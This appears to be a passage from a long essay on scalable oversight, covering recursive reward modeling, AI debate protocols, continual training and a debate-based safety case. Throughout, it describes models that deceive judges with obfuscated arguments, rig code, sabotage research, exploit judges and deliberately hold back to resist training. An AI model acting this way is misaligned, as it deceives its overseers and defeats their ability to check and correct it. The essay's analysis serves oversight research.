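Leike and colleagues compare the safety case to a proof by induction. People can judge the first system themselves, and if each trustworthy system helps them train another trustworthy one, the whole chain is trustworthy. The comparison holds only if errors stay within limits. The paper leaves open whether an assistant's small mistakes cause larger ones in the next system or whether training can correct them, for example by having other agents look for mistakes.

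The chain relies on generalization in several places. As in ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from a limited number of human scores and then has to score drafts that no person has judged. The assistants also have to generalize, because they learned to summarize and criticize simpler work than the new system produces.

The overseer must also remember to judge everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if people neglect one aspect of a task, the new system might optimize that aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest training one agent to propose how to split the judging and another to point out what the proposal omits. This works if the critic notices the omission and people can recognize that it matters.

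Some tasks that look impossible to judge become manageable with an assistant. Leike and colleagues describe these tasks with the logical formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which means that some x makes φ true for every y. One agent proposes x, such as a change to a program. An assistant looks for a y that makes it fail, such as a troublesome file path. The person checks only that one pair. The reviewer in the earlier example did not have to think of every possible path himself, because CriticGPT pointed out the folder named /safedir-private.

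This requires an assistant that can find a bad y if there is one, and a person who can recognize it. For rigged constants, the bad y is the secret number, which no assistant can find by searching. For other questions, such as whether a plan will leave people better off in fifty years, there may be no φ that a person can check.

Failures of judgment are more dangerous in recursive reward modeling than in amplification by imitation. A model trained by reward can use anything it has learned to raise its score, including knowledge of what the overseer will overlook, whereas a model that imitates the tree gains nothing in training by using knowledge the tree lacks. This difference doesn't hold for every version of amplification. Christiano and colleagues expected many important uses of it to also involve learning a reward function and training the model to score highly on it.

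### Do critiques help people judge?

Saunders and colleagues tested the kind of help that recursive reward modeling needs. They trained a model to summarize particular aspects of a text and to write critiques of such summaries. Labelers reported about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they saw eight of the model's critiques than when they worked alone.

To test whether the extra reports were correct, some labelers wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help from critiques and 27% of the time without it. The labelers who had planted the flaws judged 71% of all the problems reported with help to be real, compared with 73% of those reported without it, so the critiques did not make labelers noticeably more likely to report false problems.

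The critiques probably helped people notice things they could already judge, because the model had learned to write them from the same pool of labelers and the task took people about ten minutes at most. Voting doesn't help when labelers all tend to miss the same flaws, and Saunders and colleagues warn that their measures of quality are especially unreliable in that case.

The researchers then asked whether the model could tell that an answer was flawed without being able to name the flaw. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used the model's critiques of the answers, after a person or a program judged whether the critiques were valid and, for summaries, how serious the flaws were. If choosing by the estimates gives better answers than choosing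 by the critiques, the model may be detecting flaws that it does not put into words.

This happened with the summaries and with logic puzzles that ask for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions. Using the critiques to pick answers gave better ones in addition and reading comprehension. The gap for the summaries stayed about the same as models became more capable.

The gap suggests, but does not prove, that the model knew about particular flaws. It may instead have recognized a labeler's writing style and learned that this labeler's summaries were often poor. Still, a model that can rank answers without explaining the ranking is a problem for critique-based oversight, because the overseer can check a critique against the text but has no similar way to check an unexplained score.

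*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a more direct test of human judgment that used OpenAI's code critics. Reviewers had to decide whether a program was correct without running it or writing tests. The researchers knew the answers from running tests themselves. Reviewers who saw critiques did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. An assistant can therefore be good at finding bugs without clearly improving people's verdicts, although Leike hoped that stronger critics would show a larger effect.

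He also described training models to make their work easier to check. One model tried to solve grade-school math problems and convince a small verifier model that its answers were right, while another tried to convince the verifier of wrong answers. Over successive rounds of training, people given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging them. When researchers trained a model only to get the right answers, people became less accurate at judging its work. But in this experiment, making the model easier to check left it well short of the math performance it could have achieved.

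### AI-assisted review since 2025

Since then, companies have used AI reviewers on real software at much larger scale. The projects at OpenAI, GitHub, Microsoft and Anthropic mentioned earlier show that AI can point people to real flaws that they can then confirm. But these projects don't compare the verdicts of similar reviewers with and without AI help, so they don't answer Leike's question.

Their measures also cover only part of what reviewers might miss. A confirmation rate, like the one for Claude Mythos Preview's reports, counts false alarms among reported flaws but leaves out flaws the model never reported. OpenAI's test against known issues counts misses, but only of issues that people had already confirmed. Neither figure includes flaws that neither the people nor their assistants can recognize.

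## Where does debate stop supplying a signal?

Amplification needs a person who can think of the right subquestions, and recursive reward modeling needs an assistant that notices flaws. Debate instead relies on an opponent that earns reward for exposing a false answer.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two models, usually copies of each other. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.

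"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare every destination or remember the passport. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

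In some versions of debate, the judge has to check only one small claim at the end. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. There are 172, 97 below 512 and 75 above. Alice says 173. She then has to say how many primes are in each half, and since her two figures must add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge checks.

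About 330 rounds would be enough for all numbers of up to 100 digits, although nobody could count the primes among them one by one. The judge still only has to do addition and check whether one number is prime. Bob has the hard job of knowing which half of Alice's count is wrong.

### What the complexity theorem covers

The formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) from recursive reward modeling also describes a two-move debate, in which Alice proposes x and Bob looks for a y that defeats it. Longer debates add more moves:

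∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict on the whole exchange.

Irving and colleagues prove that such debates can settle every problem in a large class called PSPACE. A yes-or-no problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. One example is deciding who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly. The judge needs only polynomial time, meaning time that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

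The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computing power that takes.
- The judge follows a fixed procedure suited to the problem and never makes a mistake in applying it.
- The debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. They can't usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin.
- The problem has an exact definition that the judge's procedure can capture.

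Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

Debate helps with the rigged constants only if the opponent knows the secret number, in which case the opponent is rewarded for revealing it. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make such a secret harder to keep. An opponent that only suspects the constants are rigged can say so, but the reviewer can't check the suspicion.

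### Obfuscated arguments

If a wrong count of the 100-digit primes is split into two halves, no real computer could determine which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can exploit this kind of difficulty. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and kept changing the rules to prevent evasion and ambiguity. Even so, dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

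One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million blocks and says that none of them contains a factor.

Exactly one of Alice's million claims is false. Bob knows this from the fast test, but to find the false claim he would have to factor the number. Alice can't find it either. If Bob picks a block at random, he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one, and even then he faces the same problem inside that block.

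Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so his failure to find the false claim is no evidence that Alice is right. Their physics arguments had no such obvious sign that a false claim would be hard to find. To build an argument like these, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains a false claim, but even the debater doesn't know which one it is.

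Suppose a debater makes an argument that has 1,000 steps and fails if any step is false. The judge relies on debate because she can't check every step, and she has time to check only 20, chosen at random. If one step is false, she finds it 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, she sees what she would see with a sound argument: 20 correct steps, one debater who says the argument is reliable and another who says there is a flaw somewhere. Accepting such arguments rewards lies, while rejecting them penalizes true answers that need long arguments.

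Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are fairly short or that fail only if they contain many flaws. They believed many important decisions lack such an argument, for example when an expert relies on intuition that they can't prove to a layperson step by step. To supervise models that make such decisions, they wrote, people would have to either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or trust what the models had learned from data. Trusting what the models learned is the generalization assumption.

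### Writing out the whole argument

One way to stop debaters from hiding errors is to make them write out all their reasoning. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To claim that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ checks, so she could never finish, but Bob can write out the fast primality test in full.

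The name "doubly efficient" refers to the work of both the debaters and the judge. If a computation takes T steps, an honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to defend it, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. Raters could therefore help train a model to draft contracts by reading the same small number of sentences from each, whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

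Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who don't always give the same answer. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters vote on it, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction. This version needs more human judgments when small shifts in the raters' answers could change the conclusion.

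The protocol works only if the debaters can write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. A model that writes software would have to explain how and why every part of its code works. It may have no such explanation for its intuitive judgment that some code will be hard to maintain. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related protocols that use a single model and no opponent, including ones for computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as a human.

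### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter form of debate but requires Bob only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, not to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice supports her answer with a few subclaims.
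3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim.
5. At the bottom, a human judges the last claim directly.

Alice earns reward when Bob's estimates are wrong or inconsistent, but only if she correctly says in which direction.

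Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten blocks. Bob says exactly one block contains a factor and gives each a 10% chance. Alice doesn't know which one, so she will probably pick a block with no factor, and Bob's estimate for it is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that block into ten, he gives each part a 1% chance. His errors keep shrinking as she divides further, so Alice gains very little from a flaw that neither of them can find.

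The protocol can also reject true answers. Bob may be able to cast doubt on a sound argument by slightly lowering his estimate for each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win, but only when she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The lower ρ is, the less errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion.

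For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to change that conclusion, which gives a ρ of 4. A ten-step proof that fails if any step is wrong has a ρ of 10. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, the errors could be arranged so that there is always exactly one wrong step.

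For an argument five levels deep, training takes on the order of ρ⁵ debates to get a useful signal, or about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them and saving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error that an earlier definition of stability had introduced into the main theorem.

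Protection against lies does not require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her gains from lying small and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. But they construct Bob's strategy with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on questions whose answers are unknown. Training would have to find a good strategy for Bob in some other way.

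### What the proofs leave to people

The debaters need different abilities in each form of debate, but people still have to supply some of the answers.

| Form of debate | What the debaters must be able to do | What people must judge correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | Find the false step, however much computing that takes | The last claim in dispute |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Write out the whole argument and predict human judgments of it | Any step to which the opponent objects |
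| Prover-estimator debate | Answer every subclaim and give a stable argument | The claims at the bottom |

As in amplification, repeating a judgment doesn't help if most people make the same mistake. Suppose nearly all reviewers believe that a broken encryption method is safe. Bob may lose if he says it is broken, which would train both debaters to build on the reviewers' mistake. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions.

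People also have trouble weighing pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Ten studies in favor of a drug are much weaker evidence if all ten used the same faulty data. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and recursive reward modeling have no good way to combine such evidence. Both methods may therefore fail on tasks that lack clear standards and that people tend to misjudge.

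Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may overrule human answers, but only on that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other, Alice, wins only if she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

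Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule up to 100 answers. If Alice's argument rests on three expert judgments, he can overrule all three and win. An argument with several hundred independent supports could survive. To keep Bob consistent, a frozen copy of him decides which answers to overrule. Its decisions on a random sample of questions show whether it overrules too many.

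Irving points out that the value of ε depends on the choice of questions. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they usually face, but trained debaters could steer the argument toward strange questions that people usually get wrong. The rule would then allow Bob too few objections to correct those mistakes.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε, the rate of human error, without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested getting better answers from larger teams with more time and expertise, but these teams provide evidence only about questions they can settle. Another suggestion was to raise the value used for ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. This measures what the system can tolerate, not how often people are wrong. Under Irving's proposal, overseers would have to trust an estimate of human error that they can't fully test.

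### How well do judges do?

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only six in total. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the six pixels were random, the judge recognized 59.4% of the digits. In debates, the program arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time if its opponent had to commit to a digit in advance and 74.4% of the time if not.

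The programs searched for good moves on each test picture and could consult the judge during the search. They weren't trained to debate, so the experiment showed what strong play could achieve with no chance for the debaters to generalize badly.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debates about written passages that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker judges of stronger models on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the passage experiments may have come from debaters quoting text the judge could not otherwise see.

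Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and another said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that proposed the solution.

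Debate helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, raising a combined score for recognizing right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points. Judges in these pairings accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge was less likely to check the solution after receiving the critique.

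A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Debate in these tests therefore worked much like the critiques in recursive reward modeling. The debaters weren't trained in the experiment, so rebuttals may still be useful in training.

Researchers have also tested debate on human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

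In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judgments in all. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

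| Judges and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two statements. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related subtopic that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a benefit that carries over. But they report a p-value of 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for a real effect.

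Some earlier successes may be weak evidence that humans can judge stronger models. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed and finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

A few studies have used debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had practiced against copies of themselves. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less exploitation of the scoring system than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores.

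All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so they don't show how trained debaters behave on questions nobody can settle.

### Best play and trained play

The theorems describe the best strategies in a game, and training may find different ones. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One debater could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues also hope, but don't show, that nearly perfect debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge.

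Their proposal relies on generalization in two other places. A reward model predicts most of the verdicts, as in ordinary RLHF, and the model can answer questions without a debate once training is over. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research, describes the hope that every answer people rely on can be traced back to something a human fully understood. An answer given without a debate meets this standard only if the model answers as it would with an opponent ready to challenge it.

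In doubly-efficient debate, the models keep debating after training, but without a human judge. People trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This makes her answers safer only if Bob keeps objecting when he should.

Defenders of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach, which includes debate, reject the criticism that it assumes developers can give a debater the goal of finding the truth. They argue that debate's rules make honesty a winning strategy if the models are capable enough. They accept that the strategies training finds can differ noticeably from the optimal play described in the theorems.

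However, a misleading strategy may win as often as an honest one, in which case inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Prover-estimator debate offers a stronger guarantee, because the prover, Alice, answers almost all questions correctly whenever both debaters are close enough to their best strategies. But this holds only for the kinds of questions used in the game, and only if Alice can give stable arguments and the human judgments are right. Buhl and colleagues' debate-based safety case also needs separate assumptions about whether training finds these near-best strategies.

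Critics of the DeepMind approach also object to using an earlier AI system as the judge, because a new model would then probably be no more trustworthy than its judge. A defender replied that a more powerful model can be better at finding situations where models misbehave, so developers can train its successor on a wider range of cases. This could make the successor more reliable, but the judge must still recognize the misbehavior.

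Some debate researchers accept that they rely on generalization. They expect language models to keep generalizing reasonably well from questions with checkable answers to less clear-cut ones, as current models seem to do. They think debate's practical value depends on how much effort it takes to make that generalization more reliable.

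## Does training continually on real decisions remove the assumption?

Developers could also make generalization matter less by never stopping training. If people keep scoring a model's real decisions and retraining it on those scores, the model doesn't have to extend old lessons to situations nobody foresaw. A spam filter that learns this way misses a new kind of spam for a day and then starts to catch it. This is probably the strongest general reply to the argument, because it applies to every oversight scheme. But it works only if the mistakes a model makes before it catches up do little damage.

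### The low-stakes setting

Christiano made this requirement precise in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions cannot do serious harm before developers retrain the model, so only its average behavior over a long time matters. An AI system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training would violate the condition. Christiano proposed low-stakes alignment as a clean problem to solve first, and left catastrophes for later.

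He compares the model with an aligned model of similar ability, meaning one that makes the decisions people would want. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to that aligned model, within

O(ρk√T).

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, assuming an aligned model makes every later decision.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.
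- O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Suppose the model makes a million decisions with a delay of 10. Constants aside, the bound is 10 × √1,000,000 × ρ, or 10,000ρ. If every decision went as badly as possible, the loss would be 1,000,000ρ, so the bound is 1% of the worst case. If one decision can cost at most $100, that means $1 million instead of $100 million. With fewer decisions, the bound is a larger share of the worst case:

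| Decisions (T) | Bound when k = 10 | Largest possible loss | Bound as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100ρ | 100ρ | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,000ρ | 10,000ρ | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000ρ | 1,000,000ρ | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000ρ | 100,000,000ρ | 0.1% |

If one decision can lose everything, ρ is the total value at stake. A bound of 10,000ρ is then 10,000 times the most that can be lost, so it gives no protection.

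The formula comes from online learning, the study of methods that learn while making a series of decisions. To apply it, Christiano starts with an aligned model making all the decisions and hands them over to the real model one at a time. Handing over decision t costs

U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]).

Here y\*[t] is the aligned model's output and y[t] is the real model's. U[t](y) is the value people can expect if the output is y and an aligned model decides everything afterward. The losses from individual decisions add up to the total loss. If training could score every output by U[t], it would reduce exactly the loss people care about.

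### Does the bound hold for neural networks?

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the network's settings in whichever direction lowers its loss on the training data. Mathematicians have proved a √T bound for this method when the loss is convex, which means roughly that its graph is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Suppose the best settings lie at a distance D from the starting point, the slope never exceeds G, and η controls the size of each step. The total loss beyond that of the best settings is then at most

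D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Small steps make the first term large because training takes a long time to reach the minimum, while large steps make the second term large because training keeps overshooting. The bound is smallest when η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG√T.

A neural network's loss is not convex, so this proof doesn't apply. Christiano expected a similar bound anyway. He argued that when gradient descent fails to find the best settings, aligned and unaligned models both perform worse, so the fair comparison is with the best aligned model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also has to come with an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the bound requires. He called this reasoning heuristic and was prepared to revise it if experiments contradicted it.

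Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that with a method that adds random noise, total loss grows as √T even when the losses are non-convex. The proof makes the strong assumption that the method can find nearly the best settings for all past decisions at every step. This can be computationally hard, but they consider the assumption reasonable because gradient descent seems to come close in practice, even for deep networks. Their bound also grows with the number of settings, and large networks have billions.

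Continual training also requires that the model stay able to learn. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it less efficiently. The decline began after the first cycle in a model with 5 million parameters (the settings that training adjusts) and after the seventh in one with 83 million.

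Larger models therefore keep their ability to learn for longer, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that size alone can prevent its decline. Their largest model had only 314 million parameters outside its vocabulary table, which is small by current standards. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks also keep this ability for longer when their data change gradually, as data from real decisions often do. These experiments are a reason to test the heuristic over long periods of training, but they don't refute it.

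### The signal still has to be right

Even if the bound holds, its usefulness depends on how accurate the scores are. Christiano's derivation uses exact values of U[t], but he acknowledged that nobody can compute them, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that people won't learn for years. He settled for the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned model according to what people can reasonably expect at the time.

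Suppose the model from the earlier example writes a new random-number generator every day. The reviewer scores it in the evening and retrains the model overnight, so the model makes only one decision between updates. He still can't tell rigged constants from honest ones, so the model could earn perfect scores for a thousand days while rigging every generator. Retraining makes the model's behavior follow his scores more closely, which doesn't help when the scores contain no information about whether the constants are rigged.

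A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that continual training shifts the need to generalize from the model to the training signal. The model gets feedback in new situations, but that feedback has to be right in each of them. Developers can also keep correcting a reward model, but only on questions whose answers they can check.

Christiano presented the low-stakes setting as a way to isolate the task of finding a good training objective (outer alignment), not as a way around this problem. He considered assuming that models generalize correctly when the objective is good, but this would have hidden the problem of how they generalize from questions people can evaluate to questions people can't, which he called "a core issue that can't be cleanly separated from the rest of outer alignment".

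A low-stakes setting doesn't rule out disaster either. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate one step at a time. Developers could retrain the systems after every step, but they wouldn't know what to correct.

### A safety case that uses continual training

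A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe where people will use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send the agent a question. It works for about twelve hours in an offline data center, doing what would take people one to two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. The outline focuses on the risk that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

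Developers train the agent through debate and keep doing so after deploying it. Two debaters debate each of the agent's actions, for example whether it is the right next step, and every k steps the developers retrain the agent on the verdicts. The agent's finished paper goes through several more debates, and people use it only if it passes all of them.

The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
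2. When they are close to their best strategies, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continual training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Continual training does its work in the third claim. If the agent meets new kinds of questions, it faces the same pressure to be truthful as in its original training. But it also faces the same mistakes by the judges. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the remaining errors to Christiano's bound:

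O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

Suppose ε′ is 1% and k is again 10. After a million decisions, each term is 10,000ρ, or 1% of the largest possible loss. After a hundred million, the first term has fallen to 0.1%, but the second is still 1%. More training on real decisions therefore reduces the average loss from adapting to new situations, but not the average loss from mistakes that the debates never catch.

The size of ε′ depends partly on how well people judge the claims at the end of the debates. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where others can establish the right answers, but note that success there may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. The safety case therefore needs a generalization assumption about its human judges, even though the agent keeps training. Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to technical questions that don't involve value judgments,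 where they expect people to be less biased, but they still consider good human judgment one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### How much error is tolerable?

To sabotage a paper without getting caught, the agent would need to take some number of bad actions, which Buhl and colleagues call Z. They conservatively treat every mistake as if a hostile system had chosen it to do the most damage. If Z is 20 and the agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, it takes two bad actions per run on average, far fewer than the 20 it needs.

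However, a low average error rate can still include a very bad run. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 0.1% allows 2,000 mistakes. The agent could spread them evenly, or it could make them all in one run and behave perfectly in the other 999. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Buhl and colleagues work, warns that learning theory usually treats failures as random, while in the worst case an advanced model controls when they happen. It lists preventing harmful patterns among errors as a separate problem from rewarding the right behavior.

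A model can do harm without making a mistake that a judge could identify. There are usually many correct ways to write a program, and some of them make later attacks easier. If all the correct versions earn the same reward, a misaligned model can keep choosing those that make attacks easier. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes research on methods that would force a model to choose among correct answers in a suitably random way.

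Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. They wrote it to find out what researchers still need to solve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a system after developers have built it, while safety cases in other industries guide how people reduce risks throughout a system's life. With continual training, developers at least keep working to reduce risk while people use the system.

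### Behaviors the model never tries

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the scores of what it tries. If the model never tries a certain behavior, that behavior never gets a score, so training never shows that it would have scored higher. The model can then get stuck in worse behavior, however often developers retrain it. The bound compares the model with the best behavior that training could find, so it no longer applies.

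In debate, for example, a debater may be able to find the counterargument that exposes a lie but never use it. The judge accepts the lie, and training never rewards the counterargument. UK AISI points out that this can happen even if honest behavior would earn the most reward.

A model may fail to try something by accident, but researchers worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids some behaviors on purpose to influence how training changes it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models built to hold back could resist training, and that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about how they are being trained.

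The debate safety case therefore requires evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards by leaving some strategies untried, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that debater was probably already playing well. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap. They also note that such a guarantee is much less useful when the reward is unreliable. For example, a model that tried every way of choosing constants would still learn only which ones the reviewer accepts.

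### High-stakes decisions

Retraining a model cannot undo an irreversible mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes condition to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Developers could then no longer tolerate mistakes or rely on continual training to correct a model that behaves well in training but differently when a decision matters. Buhl and colleagues still see a use for their safety case, because earlier systems under careful restrictions might help with research on aligning later ones.

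Another suggestion is that a model could learn from debates about actions it is considering, before it takes any of them. The only result of an error would then often be a rejected proposal. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single dishonest answer takes effect. Both approaches need the scores to be right before anyone has seen what an action leads to.

Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture pressed Christiano on this point in a 2022 discussion. Alfour expected that AI systems would eventually have to propose complex and potentially dangerous plans to get humanity through the period of greatest risk from AI. Nobody can carry out such plans just to train a model on the results. He asked why an AI supervisor trained on safer plans should judge these well. In his example, the supervisor can judge plans that reach a day ahead. The planning model then learns to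 plan years ahead and proposes a harmful plan. The supervisor approves it, and so do the people it helps.

Christiano replied that the example doesn't explain why only the planner improved. In the system he had in mind, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one model and learn from the same data. Training that helps the model plan years ahead should therefore also help it judge such plans. People can also score a plan from the supervisor's account of what would happen, so training on dangerous plans doesn't require carrying them out.

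This answers part of the objection by giving a reason to expect that the supervisor could judge the plans. But a score given before the outcome is known is only as good as the judgment behind it. If the supervisor gives a false but convincing account of a plan, people may reward both the plan and the account. Christiano said his own work focused on cases of this kind, in which the planner implicitly understands what a plan would do but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding to answer people's questions.

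## Why does eliciting latent knowledge state the problem most sharply?

A planner and a supervisor can share one model and still fail in this way, because training may never teach the model to report what it has learned about a plan when it answers questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu built the simplest example of this failure they could in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, published in December 2021. They chose a question anyone can understand, and assumed that the model has the answer and that debate and amplification work as well as anyone could hope. They still could not find a training method certain to make the model give the answer.

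### The guarded diamond

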